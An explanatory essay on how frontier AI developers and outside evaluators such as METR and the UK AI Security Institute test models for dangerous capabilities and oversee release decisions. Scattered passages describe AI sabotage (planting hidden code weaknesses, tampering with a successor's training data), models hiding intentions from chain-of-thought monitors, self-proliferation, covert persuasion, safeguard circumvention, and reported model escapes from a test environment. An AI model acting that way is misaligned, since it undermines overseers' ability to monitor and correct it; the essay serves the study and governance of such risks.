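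OpenAI's safety leadership changed more often than the framework did. Less than a year after announcing the team, OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head at a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, announced that he was leaving while the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

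It is not clear whether Preparedness still exists as a single team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after some of the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied this. It told Constantin that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

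The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Financial Times also said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, which OpenAI doesn't dispute. Splitting up the work this way doesn't necessarily make any single test worse, and a biologist may work better among other biologists. It is more likely to weaken the job Madry described to the Senate, in which one team combined the findings on every risk and told the company what to change. OpenAI says Jain is now responsible for all of these subjects, but it hasn't said how many people combine the findings.

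In early October, David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team, and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind set out its approach in a research paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, before it had a policy. Toby Shevlane and colleagues published the paper in May 2023, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes. They distinguished whether a model has a dangerous capability from whether it is inclined to use it. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the model was misused or misaligned. Under this rule, good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't count as evidence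 that a capable model is safe.

The paper lists capabilities to test for, including hacking, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is close to ARC's concept of autonomous replication. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test their own models, but not as a substitute for giving external researchers and auditors access.

In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this approach to the company's Gemini 1.0 models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and the models' ability to reason about themselves and their surroundings. In some of the persuasion tests, paid participants talked with a chatbot that was secretly trying to get them to do something, such as click on a suspicious link.

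For self-proliferation, Phuong and colleagues improved on ARC's practice of having a person pick the best of the model's proposed next steps. That practice had made it hard to tell how much of a success was due to the model, so they measured the person's contribution in bits. An expert who chooses one of eight proposed steps contributes at most three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option from eight. Ten such choices contribute at most 30 bits. A task that a model completes with a few bits of help is closer to being within its reach than one that takes hundreds, even though it fails both when working alone. Evaluators can therefore use the measure to detect an emerging capability while the pass rate is still zero.

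The researchers found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in these models but reported early warning signs. They also had professional forecasters estimate when future models would do well on the tests.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* two months later. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and described "early warning" tests that would raise an alert before a model reached one. The company aimed to repeat the tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Revisions in 2025 added levels for harmful manipulation and expanded the section on models that might resist human control.

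Google DeepMind does not appear to have published how many people run its dangerous-capability tests. The public figures, two for Anthropic and an early one for OpenAI, are not enough to compare the three teams' sizes or to tell whether any of them has kept pace with the number and ability of the models it tests.

### From a test result to a release

An in-house result has to pass through several hands before it affects a release. OpenAI's process shows the usual order:

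1. Evaluators test versions of the model during development, compare the scores with the thresholds, and investigate anything close or surprising.
2. They report to the Safety Advisory Group. Madry said in 2023 that this would happen every month, with a faster route for urgent findings.
3. The group recommends which safeguards the model needs and whether they are good enough. In Madry's description, its members come from product and research as well as the safety teams.
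4. OpenAI's leadership decides, with a board committee overseeing it. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive decided and the board could overrule him.

The evaluators' results determine which rules apply to a model, but they rarely settle whether OpenAI can release it. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the High capability threshold if the company's leaders are satisfied with the safeguards. The leaders can therefore accept all of the results and still disagree with the evaluators about the release.

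Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar arrangements, with different people at the end.

| Developer and policy | What the evaluators' work leads to | Who decides | Who else sees or reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A report on the model's capabilities | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors |
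| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A plan for responding to an early warning | Internal councils, such as one on AGI safety | Government authorities in some cases |

None of these policies gives the evaluation team the final decision. Everyone who can overrule the team also works for the company or has a duty to it, except Anthropic's trustees, whose main power is choosing directors. At Madry's talk, an audience member pointed out that an advisory group of only OpenAI employees has a selection bias. Madry agreed that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink, and said the group would also use outside information. He had already given two reasons for audits: the company might miss something, and it cared about public accountability.

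For most of this period, the rules were strictest around release. In 2026 OpenAI moved towards Barnes's view that developers should also have to pass tests before training larger models. That May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers some models that only OpenAI's own staff use, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

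OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments that risk is acceptable already used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

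These changes give in-house evaluators more chances to stop something, but they also move important decisions to a stage when the public doesn't know the model exists. Customers can at least compare a system card with the product, but nobody outside OpenAI can check a safety case for a training run unless the company shows it to them.

In June 2026, four days after Anthropic launched its new model, Fable, the US commerce secretary imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw its most powerful models. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had told the treasury secretary about a way around Fable's safeguards and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

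Anthropic brought its models back online after reviewing their behaviour in detail with government specialists. Axios reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that OpenAI was then holding back GPT-5.6 during daily technical talks about its release. A developer's internal approval was no longer always enough to make a model available. But the government had intervened after a warning from another company's chief executive, and Axios described the process for approving later models as unfinished.

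### Ten days in February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best-known case of a model whose release was delayed by an in-house result. In February 2025, shortly before the planned release, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team received the results of a controlled trial suggesting that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held it back for ten days, according to TIME's account, as summarised by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

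Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February, days before the planned release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, got a Slack message about a concern among senior safety staff. They worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Anthropic launched the model on 24 February after a ten-day delay, so the original date was probably about 14 February.

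Anthropic published the results of small bioweapons trials the next month, apparently including the one that had caused the alarm. Participants did a written exercise on acquiring and planning to use a biological weapon, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Groups with either of the two newest Claude models seemed to do better. But even the best plan by a participant who used the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Some of the biodefence experts who red-teamed the model saw improvements in its knowledge of certain steps, while others thought it made too many serious errors to carry an attack through.

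Hours of analysis might not settle such a question, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each group has ten people, scores within a group typically vary by 20 points (the standard deviation), and the people with the model score 15 points higher on average. The standard error of that difference is 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 34. The model might provide no help at all or a great deal. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants, and a company can't recruit and test them in an evening.

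In the actual comparison, the groups also used different models. Participants from Sepal AI used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them a helpful-only model. Anthropic's employees used either a different preview version or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A difference between groups could therefore have come from the model, its refusals, or the people using it. It was also unclear how well a higher score on a written plan predicts success in a laboratory.

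Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps of acquiring a bioweapon, and released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its existing safeguards, AI Safety Level 2. It chose that level partly on the basis of analysis by the US and British government institutes, which had tested the model before release. Anthropic warned that its models were getting close to the threshold for Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the new model had crossed that threshold.

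The episode is good evidence that the team had influence. Its members ran a demanding test on an unreleased model, interpreted the results within hours, and reached the chief executive while there was still time to change the plan. Few external evaluators could have done all of that in 2025. The episode is weaker evidence about how the company acts when the stakes are higher, since the delay was short and Anthropic eventually released the model. The company's leaders also kept control of the decision throughout.

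People outside Anthropic learned about the delay late, and the company controlled what they were told. The March report describes the trials but doesn't mention that Anthropic had held the model back. In May, Bloomberg reported the warning to Amodei, but the account of the scene in the hotel room comes largely from the recollection of Graham, who called it "a fun and interesting day". The March report could have read exactly the same if Amodei had ignored the team's warning.

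### How much the teams owe to METR

ARC Evals, now METR, had wanted developers to test their own models and make commitments tied to the results. By 2024, all three companies had published such policies. METR claims some of the credit, saying that it prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it.

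The evidence for this is strongest at Anthropic. ARC described the basic bargain in its September 2022 advertisement, a year before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the broader framework that inspired its approach and for help with evaluating autonomous capabilities, and it had little reason to give an outside group undeserved credit.

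The influence is visible in OpenAI's choice of risks. Seven months after it published the results of ARC's pilot on GPT-4, the company made autonomous replication and adaptation one of Preparedness's four categories. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, co-authored Google DeepMind's 2023 paper. Google DeepMind presented its framework the next year as part of a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term for such policies.

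It is harder to argue that METR caused the companies to create the teams. Anthropic's team began in November 2022, before ARC had any GPT-4 results to show. When OpenAI announced Preparedness, it presented the team's work alongside its own contributions to the British government's AI safety summit and the voluntary commitments developers had made in July 2023. Anthropic also cited those commitments, which were made at the White House and included internal and external security testing. Governments were pushing developers in the same direction as ARC, and the developers had reasons of their own. Anthropic says the Frontier Red Team helps it move faster, because preparing evaluation plans and thresholds in advance lets it proceed with confidence.

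So METR probably had more influence on what the teams did with their results than on whether the teams existed. It now studies developers' written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies share, including conditions for halting development, efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities, set times for testing, and some internal and external oversight. METR adds that each policy reflects a distinct approach to risk.

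One part of the original plan has worked poorly. Barnes hoped that thresholds agreed in advance would ease the pressure to keep up with a reckless competitor, but developers wrote policies that let them respond to that pressure. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without similar protections. Google DeepMind warned the same year that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

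Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge in its 2023 policy never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. According to The Next Web, it now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan had also become Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, one of the two people who decided how the company had to respond to the Frontier Red Team's results. The team can measure a model as accurately as before, but Anthropic's obligations after a bad result now depend partly on companies whose models it cannot inspect.

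## 2024: external evaluators with little access

By the spring of 2024, all three developers were testing their own models for dangerous capabilities, but the outsiders who had helped start this testing had few unreleased models to work on. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) checked public documents that May to see which developers gave evaluators pre-deployment access. As far as Stein-Perlman could tell, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, although many people in AI safety assumed it had standing arrangements for pre-deployment access.

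Developers may have stopped arranging external testing because they had learned to do the testing themselves and no longer needed anyone else, or simply because they found it inconvenient. Outsiders would have had trouble telling which.

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the US government in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red teaming for every major release of a new model within scope, "drawing on independent domain experts". They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and models' ability to copy themselves. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

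A company could keep these promises without giving METR access. It could hire some biologists to question the model for a day or two, which counts as external red teaming. Stein-Perlman estimated that a red teamer might spend 10 hours with a model, while an evaluation team brings tests that took it about 10,000 hours to develop. The commitments on particular models also covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they didn't apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

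In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. External red teaming is one of the 30 indicators. The companies never promised to have an outside team run dangerous-capability evaluations, so no indicator covers that, and a developer could get full marks for red teaming in a year when METR tested none of its models.

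A low score is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence. A company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. They blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

### The survey, developer by developer

Each developer had also said something of its own about outside evaluators. The table compares those statements with the access that Stein-Perlman found.

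| Developer | What it had said | What Stein-Perlman found in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" | Outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, had tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro before release, but without fine-tuning or a version free of safety training |
| Anthropic | Its policy mentioned external audits among early thoughts about a future, more dangerous level of model | METR had tested Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and nobody since |
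| OpenAI | Independent third parties would audit the scorecards in its Preparedness Framework | METR had tested GPT-4 in the first half of 2023, and nobody since |

Of the three developers, Google DeepMind had promised the least but was the only one sharing models. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would give more detail later that year. Stein-Perlman found no such detail, except that OpenAI had shared GPT-4. In March 2023 Anthropic had said it planned to commit to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

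The survey relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements. Stein-Perlman also left out a public one, the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, until Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind pointed out the mistake. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in a June post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that those testers could turn the model's safety filters down or off. They could not remove the model's own training to refuse, which is separate from the filters, so this access helped less than it may seem.

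Stein-Perlman thought evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than ordinary users will have, because users have more time and can try techniques that nobody has thought of yet. If an evaluator with extra access still can't get a model to do something dangerous, users are less likely to manage it. To assess what would happen if someone stole the model, evaluators would need much deeper access, because a thief could retrain it without restriction.

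### METR's clarification

Around the end of May, METR said in a statement that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything, and that nobody should think of its work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no "meaningful oversight". METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected its findings to affect a release, and it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

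METR did some measuring in 2023, which in-house teams could take over, but it was not verifying anything for the public. If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself across the internet, it could have told OpenAI but would have needed permission to tell anyone else. So outsiders who needed verification did not lose a working service when the pilots ended.

In a July 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes said that nobody should consider METR to be providing this kind of oversight until external evaluators had guaranteed access, on terms that allowed a meaningful evaluation and let them disclose something about the results. At a minimum, she wanted someone outside the companies to be able to look at an evaluation and say whether it really provided evidence of safety. Reviewing evaluations is less work than testing every model, but the reviewer still needs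 to see how the developer did the test.

METR's statement also suggests that developers were not solely to blame for the limits on external evaluation. METR's top priority was the science of evaluations, and it hoped to write procedures that governments, in-house teams or other outsiders could run. Barnes told Filan that developers had tended to ask METR for evaluations, and that METR could do a bit of this work as practice but wasn't offering a "full polished service".

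### Were developers better at it?

In June 2024, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's survey recalled asking an employee of one of the companies about plans to use external evaluators. The employee reportedly said that outsiders are "very slow" and that the company's own staff are "just far better at eliciting capabilities", though the commenter was paraphrasing and named neither the employee nor the company. This is weak evidence of what any developer believed, but the argument deserves an answer because in-house teams did have better access to their models and more time with them.

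Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in its own 2024 tests, in statements quoted by Stein-Perlman in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post about the company's updated Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). After testing Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. Its prompts and tools were probably far from optimal, especially in the weapons tests, and it had removed the model's refusals by a method that might have damaged the abilities it was trying to measure. In October, Anthropic added that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

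A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the under-elicitation was significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was unlikely. The conclusion that the model was below the thresholds was probably right, but a team that leaves out step-by-step reasoning hasn't shown that it is far better than anyone else at elicitation.

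Outsiders may still have been worse, and the evidence on them is also indirect. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4, the team forecast how quickly the public would get the model to do things the team had thought it couldn't. Barnes told Filan that there were fewer such surprises than expected, which is a respectable result given how little access the team had. She also said she hadn't seen much evidence that developers were keeping really good tests to themselves, but acknowledged that they might be.

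The complaint that outsiders are slow has more merit, but in-house teams were short of time too. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company found that this schedule forced its staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and it extended the interval to six months.

### "A fabricated option"

Some people at Anthropic wanted outsiders for a different reason. *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group there, thought AI developers need to get right. Stein-Perlman later quoted him as saying that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic couldn't directly address was the need for "widely respected third-party organizations" that could adjudicate competently. An adjudicator decides whether the company's evidence is good enough, and other people have to respect the decision,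 so skill at elicitation doesn't meet this need.

Bowman's remark came up in the argument about the new policy. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman complained that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately made the important decisions, and said that a more ambitious policy would involve strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party he knew of could currently do this, and cited METR's own statement. He felt that third-party auditing was "a fabricated option", meaning one that people discuss as if it were available when it isn't.

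Stein-Perlman thought this misread METR's statement. METR had blamed non-disclosure agreements and poor access, and Anthropic could change both. It could commit to sharing models with METR before release, give it better access, and let it publish something about what it found.

METR then conceded that it was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, which it could see was annoying for them. But it thought that developers' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for work that needed few METR staff, such as reviewing a draft policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside the company to observe. In its reply under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, METR said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic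 would love more outside oversight but couldn't find anyone useful.

A developer has less to explain if no competent auditor exists, and METR benefits if people think access is the main obstacle, so each side's concessions are more informative than its accusations. METR admitted that it couldn't serve everyone, and Bowman admitted that his company needed outsiders it couldn't create by itself. These concessions suggest that there was a real shortage of evaluators, but that it didn't explain why the existing ones had so little to do.

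Practical difficulties also played a part. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic. Someone who had worked on the collaboration recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, that keeping the model running for METR was painful, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Problems like these could easily spoil a pilot, but they are a poor explanation for why a whole year passed without another one.

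### The UK institute gets in

The UK government had more staff and leverage than METR. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and each agreed to give his government access to models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the following month that the companies would give "early or priority access", while his officials were still trying to work out what that meant.

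Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that they could study the models on government computers. The companies would not consider it. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface. But if the institute's tests ran on a company's servers, the company could watch them and adjust its model to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and that individual testers wouldn't have to identify themselves. The testers, in turn, would not type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus, for example, and assume that a model able to give detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

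In June 2023, the UK's science and technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). UK AISI became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

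Access improved soon after Stein-Perlman's survey. In June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart, while METR did an initial exploration of how well the model could act autonomously. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to new models before and after release (*OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, Communications of the ACM). UK AISI also tested OpenAI's o1 before its launch, and by November had evaluated 16 models (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). According to TIME, at least three of these evaluations were pre-release tests of frontier models, including a previously unreported test of Google's Gemini Ultra.

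In joint tests, the UK and US institutes found that a version of Claude outperformed every other model they had tested on software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research. They could also "routinely" get around its safeguards. Two people told TIME that the institute found no significant new risks in Gemini Ultra.

### What the institute learned

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sorts the institute's tests into three tiers by how long they take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in capability, staff spend one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming. The most serious cases call for extensive red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

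The complaint about speed is reasonable, since a company two weeks from launch can't get the deepest testing without delaying the launch. But the delay depends partly on when the developer hands over the model. To save time, UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the format of its report before it receives a model. It was also considering doing most of its testing on earlier versions, if they were similar enough to the final one, which would require the developer to share them.

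UK AISI wanted a helpful-only model alongside the release version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to fine-tune. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers about elicitation techniques and in-house results. With this last request, it in effect conceded that in-house staff know useful things about getting the most out of their models. But they can explain much of that in a meeting, so a developer's lead in elicitation is partly another form of access that it can choose to share.

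Even with better access than METR had in 2023, UK AISI refused to certify any model as safe, because it didn't think the science was good enough. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take far more resources, and that at the current level of access some of the experiments could only be done inside the companies. The institute often didn't publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, so insurers and customers learned much less from its work than governments did. It also had to stay on good terms with the companies it tested, which Irving said was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

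### Telling skill from access

The events of 2024 don't fit well with the idea that in-house skill had made outsiders unnecessary. Anthropic's testers didn't become less capable between the survey in May and the UK institute's test in June. The UK institute had been growing, which may explain why Anthropic chose it, but capacity is a weaker explanation for the August agreements, since the US institute's budget was, according to TIME, about a tenth of the UK institute's. The companies' wish for good relations with governments probably mattered more than any change in what their own staff could do.

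The fairest criticism of developers is that they gave outsiders access too shallow for a strong test. They did not just withhold access, since Google DeepMind shared models throughout and METR turned down some of the role that others wanted it to play. Stein-Perlman suspected that access was too shallow even in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests. Anthropic's documentation described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and Stein-Perlman argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the company would have mentioned it if the UK institute had received deeper access. This inference is reasonable, although it rests on what Anthropic did not say.

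A controlled comparison could measure how much access matters. Suppose an in-house team with full access gets a model to complete 60% of a set of tasks, and an outside team with ordinary access gets 35%. The 25-point gap could come from the teams' skill or from their access. Suppose the outside team then gets the same access and time. If its score rises to 55%, access and time explain 20 of the 25 points. If it rises only to 40%, they explain 5, and the developer's staff are much better at the work. No developer published a comparison like this in 2024. By mid-2025, external evaluations sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests had, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. This is evidence against a large, general in-house lead.

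A dated record of requests would show which evaluators asked to test which models, what access they wanted, and which developers refused. In 2024 a SecureBio staff member said publicly that the organization would like to test models for biological risks before release, but this offer doesn't show whether any developer refused. METR suggested one way such a record might come about. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it wrote that if it had a formal arrangement with a developer and missed an evaluation for lack of staff, both sides would probably want to say publicly that METR was at fault.

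## 2025 to mid-2026: outsiders check the developers' safety reports

By 2025 the in-house teams were publishing long reports on their tests, so outsiders could check whether a report's results supported its conclusion even when no developer would share a model. Stein-Perlman did this in June 2025 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the results mostly did not support the conclusions.

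### The missing step

OpenAI's report on o3 gives the model's scores on four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman found no explanation of how OpenAI reached that conclusion from these scores, or of what result would have changed it.

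OpenAI similarly said that its models weren't succeeding at professional-level capture-the-flag hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous. In these challenges, the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's Deep Research model had solved 70% of them without using the internet. That may not be enough to make a model dangerous, but OpenAI didn't say what success rate would be.

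In both cases OpenAI did not explain how the score related to the risk. For biology, it could have argued that novices fail mainly at hands-on laboratory work, which written questions don't measure, so a model can match experts on those questions and still not help a novice enough to succeed. This argument is plausible, and biologists could have tried to refute it. OpenAI could also have named a threshold beforehand, as it later did for the virology questions it gave to Astra.

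The critique is that readers couldn't tell why OpenAI thought o3 wasn't dangerous, though this isn't evidence that it was. Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily make their reasoning clear by explaining how they interpret their results.

Weak elicitation is harder to fix, and outsiders mostly can't see it. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking such examples, because the companies hadn't published enough for a systematic comparison.

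### What developers wanted from outsiders

Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gave the developers' side of the argument. It describes a process in which internal teams test what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" this work, and developers use them where they think it appropriate.

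The Forum gives outsiders three functions. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects. In robustness assessments, outsiders use their own methods to test the developer's safety claims. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders might rerun its tests, examine whether those tests measure the right thing, or conduct what the Forum calls a holistic review, which means reading the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.

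Hiring more specialists can reduce a developer's need for outsiders to supplement its evaluations, but not its need for them to confirm the results. The Forum accepts that such confirmation can build confidence in a developer's safety claims, but adds that there are other ways to build it.

The main disagreement about outside evaluators is over who decides when to bring them in, since few people would argue that they should replace the in-house teams. The Forum leaves that decision to developers. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, while a model close to one might also need independent testing. But the developer's own tests determine how close a model appears to be. If the in-house team fails to draw out a model's full capabilities, the model will look farther from the threshold than it is, so it will get less outside scrutiny when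 it needs more.

The Forum's caution has some basis. It points out that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that there are no technical standards for them, and that exact replication may expose trade secrets. These are reasons to limit what outsiders do at present, but they don't justify letting the company under review set the limits.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) had made a different case for outsiders in April. Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, presented work by a group from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society. He called the in-house teams "phenomenal" but thought they could not cover the "massive surface area" of possible flaws. The group estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in dozens of languages. A company's testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of each, or enough doctors and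 lawyers to recognise every kind of bad advice.

A bigger team doesn't solve this. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flaw appears once in a million conversations. Testers who run 100,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, users run into it about 100 times daily.

Most of those users have nowhere useful to report it. According to Longpre, people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post about it on social media. By contrast, researchers who find conventional software security holes often have legal protection, an established way to report them, and a chance of being paid. Google alone had paid out $12 million in the previous year. Longpre wanted the same for other AI flaws, with a standard form and a way to alert every affected company, since a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards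 may defeat others' too.

This would find flaws that no in-house team could. But the reports would come after release, from people who see only the finished product. They could tell a developer that its chatbot gives bad medical advice in Tagalog, for example, but they would need to see the company's private evidence to check whether the developer had described its training methods accurately.

### The pilot review

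In summer 2025 Anthropic gave METR that kind of access. Anthropic had written a trial version of a risk report, a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptably low. It covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes much of a company's code might plant a hidden weakness in it or tamper with the training data of its successor. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It reasoned that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

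METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, and samples of data from earlier tests. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

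METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers search this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still having them.

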